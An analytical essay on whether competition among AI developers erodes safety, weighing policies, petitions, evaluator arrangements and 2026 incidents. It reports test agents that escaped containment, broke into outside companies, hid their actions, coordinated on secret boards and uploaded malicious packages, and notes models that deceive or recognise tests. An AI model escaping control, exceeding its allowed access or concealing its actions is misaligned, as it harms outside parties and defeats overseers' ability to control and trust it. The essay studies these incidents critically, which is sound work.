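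Anthropic blamed a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. One executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

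Competition was not the only reason. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it often could not tell whether a model had reached one of its thresholds. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not show that they were dangerous, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were available. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, found that the highest standard of security for a model's weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

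A company with no rivals would have faced some of the same difficulties. If it had promised to pause until it met an impossible standard, it might well have rewritten the promise too.

But an appendix to the new policy is better evidence that rivals mattered. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. It makes no such promise for a close race against rivals that lack strong safety measures.

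Anthropic has described how it would behave both with and without close rivals. The difference in behavior can't be explained by the difficulty of the safeguards, which would be the same in both cases. This is evidence for the conduct claim even if Anthropic's motives are unselfish, since a developer that fears a reckless rival can have good reasons to hurry. However, these are promises about situations that may never occur, and Anthropic itself would judge whether it had a significant lead.

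### What employees have said

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The next day, Fortune (2026) reported that it had more than 1,200 signatories. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

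These people are well placed to describe the pressure, and some help decide how fast their companies move. Their statement supports the part of the conduct claim about speed. They don't allege that any company has shortened its tests or ignored a bad result, so their statement is less specific than Toner's testimony.

Seventy-six signatories added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give people time to make the technology safe, "but no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Micah Carroll, who works on the risks of misaligned models at OpenAI, feared that competition between countries would leave less and less room for error. Of the two, only Gao was describing how companies already behave.

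Employees who disagreed had no reason to sign, so the petition doesn't show how common these views are. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the petition wasn't a revolt against management. Companies may like this explanation of their speed because it places the responsibility on their rivals. But a company that only wanted good publicity had safer options than inviting the government to control its main business.

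A binding agreement would test the signatories' explanation. If companies slowed down once they could verify that their rivals were doing the same, competition had probably kept them from slowing down earlier. If they instead found new reasons to continue at full speed, the petition would look more like an excuse.

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and has since given talks to employees of AI companies. He told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the companies continually discussed internally whether they should stop. His account suggests that worried employees remain but haven't persuaded their companies to stop. It doesn't show whether rivals, investors or disagreement about the danger kept the companies from stopping.

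### The break-ins of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents had been trying to raise their score on a test of cybersecurity skills. Axios reported that Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, adds that the agents had concealed what they were doing. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident.

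Other companies then reported incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. It also blamed the models, which had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

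CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar incident, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Amodei described the incidents at companies other than OpenAI as less severe than the attack on Hugging Face, which had done little economic damage.

These incidents give some support to the accident claim's assumption that developers can lose control of systems they are testing. They support the conduct claim only if the precautions failed because the companies were rushing to keep up with rivals. The precautions could also have failed because of inexperience, since few people had ever contained agents this capable, or because of poor management, if nobody was responsible for checking the set-up.

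Four companies that were racing each other had similar accidents within a few months. Competition could explain this, but so could the demanding tests that all four were running on a new generation of agents. Suppose someone is 50% confident that competition made the companies careless, and thinks a series of incidents like this had a 60% chance if it did and a 50% chance if it did not. The incidents should then raise their confidence only to about 55%.

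Internal records could change that estimate a lot. Investigators could check whether an engineer asked for another week to inspect the connections and a manager refused because of a launch date. They could also compare tests that companies ran shortly before a launch with similar tests that had no deadline. If set-up mistakes were equally common in both, hurry would be a poor explanation for them.

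### Companies that held back

A few weeks after the last of Anthropic's disclosures, OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

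OpenAI withheld the model despite having close rivals and a great deal of money at stake, which counts against any theory that competition makes companies release whatever they have. It is weaker evidence that competition has no effect. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so a company that cared only about sales might also have shelved it. Another accident would have been especially embarrassing two months after the disclosure about Hugging Face. OpenAI also went only a few weeks past its planned date without a new flagship, because it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

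A better test would be a model that customers would like but that poses a serious danger to other people, for example because it could help a few users make a weapon. Commercial interest would then conflict with safety.

Anthropic also held back by postponing pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November 2026 to at least January 2027. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which was mainly meant to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company used the time to move more staff to security and monitoring,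 and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

The delay set Anthropic back if Amodei's account of the race is right, but it also fits the theory that a leader will hold back when the danger is high and a pause would reduce it. In September, Karpf described Anthropic as the company that was winning. We would need to see whether it makes similar delays after a rival overtakes it to know whether its caution depends on its lead.

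Other signs suggest that safety work has not collapsed. *Have we already lost?* (2026), an essay from April, observes that most of the safety teams at leading developers in 2024 had survived and many had grown. It adds that practical methods for aligning models had kept working at higher capability levels than some people expected, with no known attempts by models to sabotage their developers' work. It also notes that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes good results harder to trust. The essay's optimism about methods needs some revision because of the break-ins a few months later, but they don't affect its observation about safety teams.

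In October Anthropic met a goal it had set for January 2027. It had promised to develop an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and to make that method at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes the automated system the company built. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, but it had made the target date and measure public beforehand, which makes this better evidence than a general claim to take safety seriously.

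None of this rules out a race incentive, because safety work can grow and still be less than it would be without rivals. Suppose that four weeks of testing used to be enough, but more dangerous models need eight. If a company increases its testing from four weeks to six, but would have done eight without competitors, competition has shortened its testing by two weeks.

### A race to the top?

Competition could also make companies safer. Anthropic says that within a few months of its first scaling policy, in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "race to the top". When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice afterward.

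This mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete for staff as well as customers, but the evidence for it comes from someone who benefits if people believe it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how important the practice is. He also objects that Anthropic has to compete at the frontier to have the most influence, which encourages others to go faster. Amodei acknowledges this tension.

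Something similar may be happening in China. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers had published a safety report with only 3.6% of them. She also describes a change in recent weeks. Tencent published an 81-page report on its latest model that included outside tests, DeepSeek commissioned a study of whether one of its models could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced its latest model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

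Safety reporting increased in a fiercely competitive market, which counts against the view that competition always pushes standards down. But companies may have been responding to the Chinese government more than to each other, since it had added loss of control to its list of AI risks in September and was planning new legislation. A longer report also doesn't prove that a company spent longer on testing.

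Embedded evaluators are a third case. In October 2026, *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an Anthropic employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

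OpenAI's announcement came about a month after Anthropic's, as we would expect if OpenAI copied Anthropic. But according to Amodei, the September White House accord had recommended similar steps to the whole industry, so both companies may have been preparing for government pressure.

Karpf doubts that the evaluators will be independent. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, are effective because the law requires banks to admit them and regulators can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects an evaluator who works beside much better-paid Anthropic staff to apply for a job there eventually. He also quotes another critic's view that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. His objection will be easier to assess once evaluators have published something that drives away a company's customers or delays a launch, and we can see whether those evaluators keep their access.

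### Amodei's plan and its critics

In September, Amodei argued for slowing AI development. He said that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly that summer, and that within 6 to 12 months agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over huge numbers of computers. He proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic would act alone only on the evaluators. Within a day, according to Martin, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed that development should slow down.

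In November he proposed legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit evaluators. It would also limit how quickly companies could use AI to improve AI. For example, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic would start with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If people lost control after six more generations of models, waiting 14 days for each would add only 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months, close to the extra "year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the danger. So on Häggström's assumptions, Anthropic's voluntary wait would add less than a quarter of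 the time its chief executive recommends for everyone.

The gap between a 14-day wait and one of 60 to 90 days roughly indicates how much competition matters to Anthropic. Häggström says that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that rivals will do the same, and The Straits Times also attributes the gap to competitive and investor pressure. But Amodei described the 14 days as an experiment and said that Anthropic might extend the period, so part of the gap may reflect caution about an untried rule. We could attribute most of the gap to competition if Anthropic moved to 60 days as soon as OpenAI agreed to match it, but not if Anthropic did so without any agreement.

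Karpf sees commercial motives in the September plan. He believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that every proposal would benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals and already followed many of the practices it wanted the government to require. A limit on speed could also protect a leader from being overtaken. Karpf also wrote that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Anthropic went ahead with the sale in November.

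A proposal can be both self-interested and right, so this criticism bears more on Amodei's motives than on his account of the race. It would be more persuasive if he supported only rules that hurt his competitors, but in November he opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm and argued that states should generally be free to pass stricter laws. Both positions could be expensive for Anthropic. Mowshowitz, who agrees with him on both, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

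Investors are another source of pressure. Mills reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and argues that leading developers will have to outpace their competitors to profit from that spending. Martin notes that AI shares fell in the week after the September essay. Yet Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning Amodei announced the training delay. Share prices move for many reasons, so neither change is strong evidence about whether investors punish caution.

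### Separating competition from other causes

The leading developers have had close rivals throughout the period when most of these events took place. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of competition, because there was no leading developer without close rivals to compare them with during that period.

Anthropic's history shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of competition. In 2024 many people thought that it trailed OpenAI, and its policy then contained a commitment to pause. By 2026 it was competing for the lead, and it dropped the commitment. But its models had also come much closer to the thresholds at which it might have had to pause, and a promise is easier to make when it is unlikely to apply soon. Anthropic could therefore have changed its policy because competition was closer, because it might soon have had to pause, or for both reasons, and the dates alone don't show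 which.

Researchers could instead use the timing of rivals' releases to estimate how competition affects testing. Suppose a company cuts its testing from 60 days to 40 after a competitor launches a similar model. Over the same months, a developer of specialised models with no close competitor goes from 60 days to 50 because automated tests have improved. If better tests saved both companies the same amount of time, they explain 10 of the 20 days the first company cut, and the other 10 are a reasonable estimate of the effect of the rival's launch.

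The comparison works only if the two developers would otherwise have changed in the same way. It would also miss any effect that was there all along. A company that expects rivals to launch at any moment may keep its testing short all year and not shorten it further when one does.

If testing times typically differ from their average by about 15 days, researchers would also need around 35 releases soon after a rival's launch and 35 at other times to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-day difference in average testing time. A single company might take years to make that many releases, but several together could do it sooner. Embedded evaluators could record when each test began and ended, when staff asked for more time, and what managers decided. They could publish averages without revealing anything about the models.

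Different explanations also predict different behaviour after an accident. If inexperience caused the break-ins, they are likely to become rarer as companies learn to contain their agents, even if the race gets closer. If competition was the main cause, companies are likely to tighten their controls for a while, then relax them when a rival gets ahead. If companies were mostly concerned about publicity, they are likely to improve their reports and announcements more than the security of internal tests, which outsiders can't see.

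The table rates how strongly each observation can be attributed to competition, given the other explanations.

| Predicted change | Observation | Strength of attribution to competition |
|---|---|---|
| Testing becomes shorter | News reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews | Weak: automated tests may explain it |
| Safety rules come to depend on rivals' behaviour | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Strong for the written rule, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has lowered its safeguards |
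| Developers stop promising to pause alone | Anthropic dropped its commitment in 2026 but still promises to delay if it has a clear lead | Fairly strong: unclear thresholds and impractical safeguards also contributed |
| Developers go faster than they would if everyone slowed down | More than 1,200 employees cited competitive pressure, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait when its chief executive recommends 60 to 90 | Moderate: the employees chose to sign, and the wait is an experiment |
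| Carelessness leads to accidents | Agents under test at four companies entered outside systems | Weak: set-up errors and inexperience could explain them |
| Companies release models that fail safety tests | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | None: the opposite happened, though the model's faults might also have put off customers |
| Safety work shrinks | Most safety teams survived, many grew, and Anthropic and OpenAI admitted outside evaluators | None: safety work grew, but it might have grown more without rivals |

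## Were the claims that race fears were overstated justified?

Sceptics judged the fear before most of this evidence existed, and some of its supporters declared it proved within weeks of the break-ins. The five questions for judging a warning apply to both groups: what the forecaster said beforehand, whether the condition held, whether there was enough exposure, whether the leading indicators moved, and whether anyone acted on the warning.

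### The runaway leader

In his August 2025 post, David Sacks disputed the idea that the company with the best AI model would use it to build a better one, which would help build a better one still, until nobody else could catch up. He made three observations, which Marginal Revolution reprinted in full: the leading models had similar scores on standard tests, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising in areas such as coding and mathematics. Axios took his main point to be that fear of one dominant model now looked far-fetched.

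This close clustering is good evidence that a runaway had not already begun. If, for example, such clustering had a 20% chance during a runaway and an 80% chance otherwise, someone who had been 50% sure of a runaway should have dropped to 20%. But in a more careful version of the story, the runaway starts only when AI can do much of the work of AI research. Amodei dates that change to roughly the summer of 2026, a year after Sacks wrote. The early signs still favour Sacks, since the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart that November.

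The fear of a race differs from the fear of a runaway leader. It applies when rivals are close enough for a small lead to matter, as in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, and Sacks was reporting that rivals were that close. The clustering he described was evidence against a runaway leader, but it also met one of the main conditions for the race fear, so testing of that fear could begin.

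A better argument from the same facts is that if nobody can keep a lead, being first is worth little, so companies have less reason to cut corners for it. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a blog post, argues that Thomas Edison perhaps won the electricity "race", but the balance of power between countries did not change, and every developed country has electricity today. This is a good reason for governments not to panic about coming second. It is less reassuring about companies, because Edison got rich, and the hope of getting rich may be enough to make a company hurry. Sacks could not easily have used this argument, since he praised competition for helping America "win the AI race".

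Sacks also expected models of similar strength to keep each other in check. That might stop one system from dominating the rest, but it would not prevent ordinary accidents. If each of five developers has an independent 2% chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one is almost 10%.

His own post gives evidence that exposure was low. He wrote that models needed heavy prompting and that people had to check their output. Systems that could do so little alone had few opportunities to cause the feared accidents. He also said that vigorous competition "brings out the best in everyone", but gave no figures on testing or safety spending to support this.

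Sacks was justified in saying that no company had taken a runaway lead in AI, and he added that this could change. But his claim that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" was much broader, and the fear of a race was untested in August 2025.

### Falling misalignment scores

After a panel in Chicago, an audience member told Rinehart that competition might make companies skimp on testing. Rinehart (2026) replied in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models had also given companies strong reasons to build better tools for alignment, or making models behave as intended.

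Rinehart's main evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations and tries to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery of the user and other faults. A second model then scores the result. Misalignment scores fell sharply over 2025 even as models became more capable, and Rinehart credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with significant progress.

A company that had given up on safety would be unlikely to produce better-behaved models, so the falling scores are evidence against the crudest fear, that competition would make companies abandon safety. But the conduct claim is about whether developers take less care than they would without rivals. They could be doing so even as scores improve, because Petri measures only how models behave.

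A score per conversation is also a poor measure of total harm. Suppose a model misbehaves in 8 of every 1,000 tasks one year and 2 of every 1,000 the next, while people give it ten times as many tasks. The rate has fallen by three quarters, but there are two and a half times as many faults. Once developers have a score to aim for, they may also train models that do well in audits without behaving equally well elsewhere, and this danger grows as models get better at recognising tests. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, called Petri the first "alignment metric to hill-climb on", while acknowledging that it isn't perfect.

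Rinehart's causal claim is weaker than his description of the trend. He says that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was "a different story altogether", yet xAI faced the same rivals as the other three companies, so competition was evidently not enough to make a company improve. Petri could explain the progress elsewhere, because a fault that is easy to measure is easier to fix, whether or not a company has competitors.

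Still, customers do want reliable models, and *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, acknowledges some merit in the view that markets reward safety. We could test this view by comparing the different faults that Petri looks for. If customers are driving the improvement, flattery and deception, which mostly hurt them, should decline faster than help with misuse, which mostly hurts other people. If all of these faults decline at the same rate, something besides sales must be contributing.

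Rinehart takes a second argument from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that societies have to search for safety by trying things, and often learn only afterwards which precautions worked. Rinehart concludes that anyone who stops the search because the next step might be dangerous also gives up the knowledge needed to manage the danger. This is a serious objection to a long pause, but it isn't an argument for competition, because the fear is that companies in a hurry will search less for safety. The argument also assumes that people can recover from the mistakes they learn from.

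Rinehart admits that the trend may not hold "at the next order of magnitude of capability", and mentions Anthropic's Mythos as an example of what might strain it. This is a large concession, because the race fear depends partly on models being capable of serious harm. The caveat mattered about seven weeks after his article, when OpenAI saw its models escaping from a closed test environment, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Rinehart describes Petri as examining a model in conversation, which is very different from watching a thousand agents work together.

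Rinehart was therefore right that models had become better behaved while companies competed, which refutes any prediction that competition would make every model worse. But he did not show that competition caused the improvement, and his evidence does not refute the rest of the conduct claim.

### Sectors and regulators

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but took decades to spread.

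Narayanan and Kapoor call races to the bottom on safety extremely common, and list garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats, mines and early aviation as examples. Companies in those industries could leave other people to bear the harm from poor safety, and customers could not judge safety for themselves. Then regulators used inspections, liability and labelling to hold companies responsible for the harm, and the races ended. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI races might happen in some sectors and not in others, and that each sector needs its own rules.

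The main example for these claims is self-driving cars. Waymo put its cars on the road cautiously and had the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence, and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla, also aggressive, was facing lawsuits, and the outcome was undecided. With only four companies, the safest would come out on top a quarter of the time by luck alone. Cruise's failure is more convincing than the correlation, because losing its licence was a large part of why it fell behind, but that is evidence for licensing at least as much as for competition.

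Narayanan and Kapoor also give social media as a counterexample. TikTok pushed other companies to rely more on algorithms that choose what people see, and regulators were slow to respond. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whose product failed, but researchers still disagree about what harm social media does. Their argument therefore implies that competition should reward careful companies where people can trace harm to its source and someone can punish it, and careless companies elsewhere. This fits the 2019 paper by Askell and colleagues, who worried about AI because they expected regulation and liability to be weak.

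Narayanan and Kapoor's argument was less accurate about where trouble would start. They were more worried about careless use of AI than about races to develop it, but the agents of 2026 broke into outside systems while their developers were still testing them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) said they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

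They think their *continuity hypothesis*, that AI progresses gradually enough for dangerous behaviour to become visible before it can do serious harm, has held up. The agents were indeed bad at hiding their tracks and did limited damage. But the public didn't always find out quickly. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a widely used library of code, and OpenAI didn't confirm it until September.

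Regulation, the remedy they propose, also has gaps where developers test their models. Constantin reported that European rules might not cover the model that OpenAI blamed. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the European duty to report such incidents has key limitations and that American state laws may be ill-equipped for them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves tried to explain why governments have been reluctant to invest in making society more resilient. The claim that regulation can end a race is well supported, but it does not follow that regulation will end this one.

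A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened investigations into OpenAI, and the results could show which of the two examples AI developers resemble. OpenAI's position will look like Cruise's if it loses customers, money or permission to run such tests as a result, and more like that of the social media companies if the investigations lead to nothing.

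The journalist Derek Thompson, summarising the view, says new technologies normally go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. This makes the break-ins unsurprising, but almost any outcome would fit the view unless its supporters say when regulation will catch up. They might predict, for example, an 80% chance that by the end of 2028 the United States or the European Union will require outside checks on containment before companies test such agents.

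Narayanan and Kapoor have at least been strict about evidence in their favour. Many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing in August 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that readers who had moved towards their view because of this disappointment might have misunderstood it. The economist Tyler Cowen was less cautious. He was pleased with GPT-5, but when he reprinted Sacks's post he took the model as a sign that extreme scenarios were mistaken. A single release is weak evidence about changes that both sides expect to take years.

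So their conditional claim stands, and history supports it. As they acknowledge, they were wrong to expect companies to take basic precautions. Their claim that sector rules can prevent races in the use of AI is still largely untested, because companies have only begun to use capable agents in dangerous settings.

### A pressure too weak to matter

Some sceptics accept that competition makes AI companies hurry and take more risk, but doubt that the effect is large. They point out that other pressures slow AI down, because politicians get credit for export controls, tariffs and regulation while the whole world shares the losses from the delay. They add that developers have a large stake in both the risks and the benefits, so what is best for a developer can't be very far from what is best for everyone.

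The second point is doubtful for accidents, since a company rarely pays for most of the damage it does to strangers. A stronger version is that a developer also ignores most of what other people lose when a useful system arrives late. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. If delay harms the public greatly, some of the hurry that competition causes may do good.

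The five invented developers who each skipped a month of testing together imposed an expected loss of $225 million on the public. The public was still $75 million better off if users gained $300 million from having the systems a month sooner, but $125 million worse off if they gained only $100 million. The race incentive is the same in both cases, so someone can accept the conduct claim and still deny that the race is harmful overall. Nobody has measured the loss or the gain for real companies.

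These sceptics did propose a test. If companies wanted everyone to slow down but felt they couldn't do it alone, they would lobby for a general slowdown while going as fast as they could themselves. The sceptics knew of no such lobbying and took this as a sign that companies did not want a general slowdown.

In 2026, the leaders of rival AI companies publicly supported pacing frontier development. Amodei published his plan on 12 September, and *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Altman agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier". Musk replied only "Dario is right", which Grech used as the paper's title. Amodei proposed a legal speed limit in November, and Mowshowitz wrote in December that OpenAI also wanted to pace development.

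Suppose such appeals were 60% likely if the race incentive is strong and 20% likely if it is weak. Someone who began 50% confident that the incentive is strong should now be 75% confident. That is probably too high, because agreeing with a rival on social media commits nobody to anything. Two days after the essay, President Trump called its premise a "sick conspiracy", and Grech noted on 17 September that neither Altman nor Musk had since defended the idea. The companies may also have wanted a slowdown only because the break-ins had frightened them or, in the leader's case, because a speed limit would protect its lead. If those motives made the appeals 40% likely even with a weak incentive, confidence should rise only to 60%.

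The sceptics deserve credit for naming a result that would count against them. That result occurred, and it is moderate evidence against their view. Their main claim, that the gap between private and public interests is small, remains untested.

### Was the 2023 pause call wrong, or early?

Amodei argues that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers could have done little with the extra time. Studying that year's weak models to learn how to align later systems, he writes, would have been like trying to understand human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal.

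A pause adds time at the stage when it happens. A six-month pause in 2023 would have given researchers six more months with GPT-4, but no extra time with the agents of 2026. They might not even have gained the full six months, because chips would have kept improving and companies could have caught up quickly. Amodei's objection is sound for research that needs capable agents.

Other work did not need capable agents. The pause letter asked labs to spend the six months developing shared safety protocols, audited by independent experts. Amodei called for common safety standards and outside evaluators in his 2026 plan. In *We're Not Ready*, a 2023 essay, Holden Karnofsky wrote that the world would pause at once if it were up to him. He thought adequate protection would require huge advances, including information security that could take years to build up. Anthropic used part of its 2026 training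 delay for that kind of work. Karnofsky also hoped for breakthroughs in alignment science, but admitted that nobody could say when they would come. Amodei's objection is much stronger against that hope than against the case for better security.

The letter gave no probability or date for disaster, so it is too vague to judge as a forecast. We should judge its proposal by what people could have known in March 2023, when GPT-4 was about a week old and nobody knew what its successors would be able to do. Suppose a six-month pause would have cost $50 billion in delayed benefits, and the next generation of models might have caused a disaster costing $5 trillion. If the pause was sure to prevent the disaster, it would have been worthwhile if the chance of disaster was above 1%. If nobody had a good use for the time, so that the pause had only a one-in-ten chance of preventing the disaster, the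 chance of disaster would have had to be above 10%.

Someone who believed the danger was 3% could have been right either to sign or to refuse, depending on how useful they thought the time would be. The next models did no great harm, but that doesn't settle which choice was right. Amodei's view isn't merely hindsight, because he did not sign in 2023 either.

Other critics do rely on hindsight. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. A blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), responded that these were the people who had worried about GPT-2, which "in hindsight seems quaint, not dangerous", though it allowed that they might be right this time. A false alarm is a fair reason to trust someone a little less, but it is a weaker reason if they said they were unsure, as OpenAI did in 2019.

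Calling a warning "early" can also be an excuse, unless its supporters can say what would make the time right. The letter set a threshold, systems more powerful than GPT-4, but it was too low for the dangers the letter described. Companies have since passed it many times without a catastrophe. Amodei's warning that agents may soon be able to take over much of the internet is easier to check because the period it covers ends in September 2027. By then, outsiders should be able to test whether agents have that ability, even if none has used it.

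A pause in 2023 would have been too early for studying dangerous agents, but nobody has shown that it would have been useless for security or for agreeing on standards.

### Did the break-ins prove the fear right?

By September 2026, commentators were confidently arguing the opposite. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, compared the summer's incidents to cockroaches, because seeing one usually means there are many more. He listed the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed, as well as a German wiki that OpenAI admitted its agents had hacked. Security researchers reported attacks on more than two dozen other sites, but OpenAI had not confirmed them.

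The comparison makes a reasonable point about detection. If the public hears of only three in ten such incidents, nine known incidents imply about thirty in all. But the earlier quiet years may also have had unreported incidents. Underreporting therefore weakens the claim that those years refuted the fear more than it strengthens the claim that 2026 proved it.

Most of the attacks Futrelle lists also came from one company's agents during testing, so they tell us a lot about that company and much less about AI companies in general. The incidents at other companies add some evidence, but far less than thirty independent accidents would.

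People also disagree about the cause. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to the phrase "rogue agents" because it distracts from the managers who decided how to run the tests. They warn that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour may end up building the company's defence for it. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents and that panicked commentators had accepted the industry's story about how powerful its products were. Kapoor and Narayanan report that security specialists mostly blamed a failure to take basic precautions, and agree that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

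Higgins presents this as a correction to the alarm, and it does make the agents seem less formidable. But it supports the race fear in particular. If OpenAI left out precautions it knew about, haste is an obvious possible explanation, whereas agents that defeated every sensible precaution would have shown that the technology is hard to control with or without rivals. According to Constantin, OpenAI's own report says the company saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation continue. The reasons for that decision could show whether haste or poor judgment was to blame.

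The attack on Hugging Face did little damage. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents reached four accounts and that researchers called the attack noisy and stoppable. A later report by independent investigators made the agents' behaviour look worse, but not the damage much larger. Futrelle says it described about 1,200 agents that used secret message boards to plan the attack and a cover-up. Researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI called their actions "benign".

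Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the investigation, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She knew the evidence better than almost anyone, but no one can score her statement because there is no agreed scale from an ordinary hack to a takeover. A probability of a takeover by a certain date would be easier to judge. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further, describing a series of "secret AI civilizations". Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that companies must improve containment, but thought Patel's language was misleading. Vivid language makes a near miss seem closer to disaster, much as imagining many detailed futures for Canada affected the judgment of Tetlock's experts.

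Futrelle also quotes people who expect far worse. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. If the chance were exactly 10%, spread evenly over the decade, it would be about 1% a year. Humanity's survival through 2026 would therefore have been almost certain under both Hubinger's forecast and a much more relaxed one. The break-ins can support his figure only indirectly, by showing that developers can lose control of their agents.

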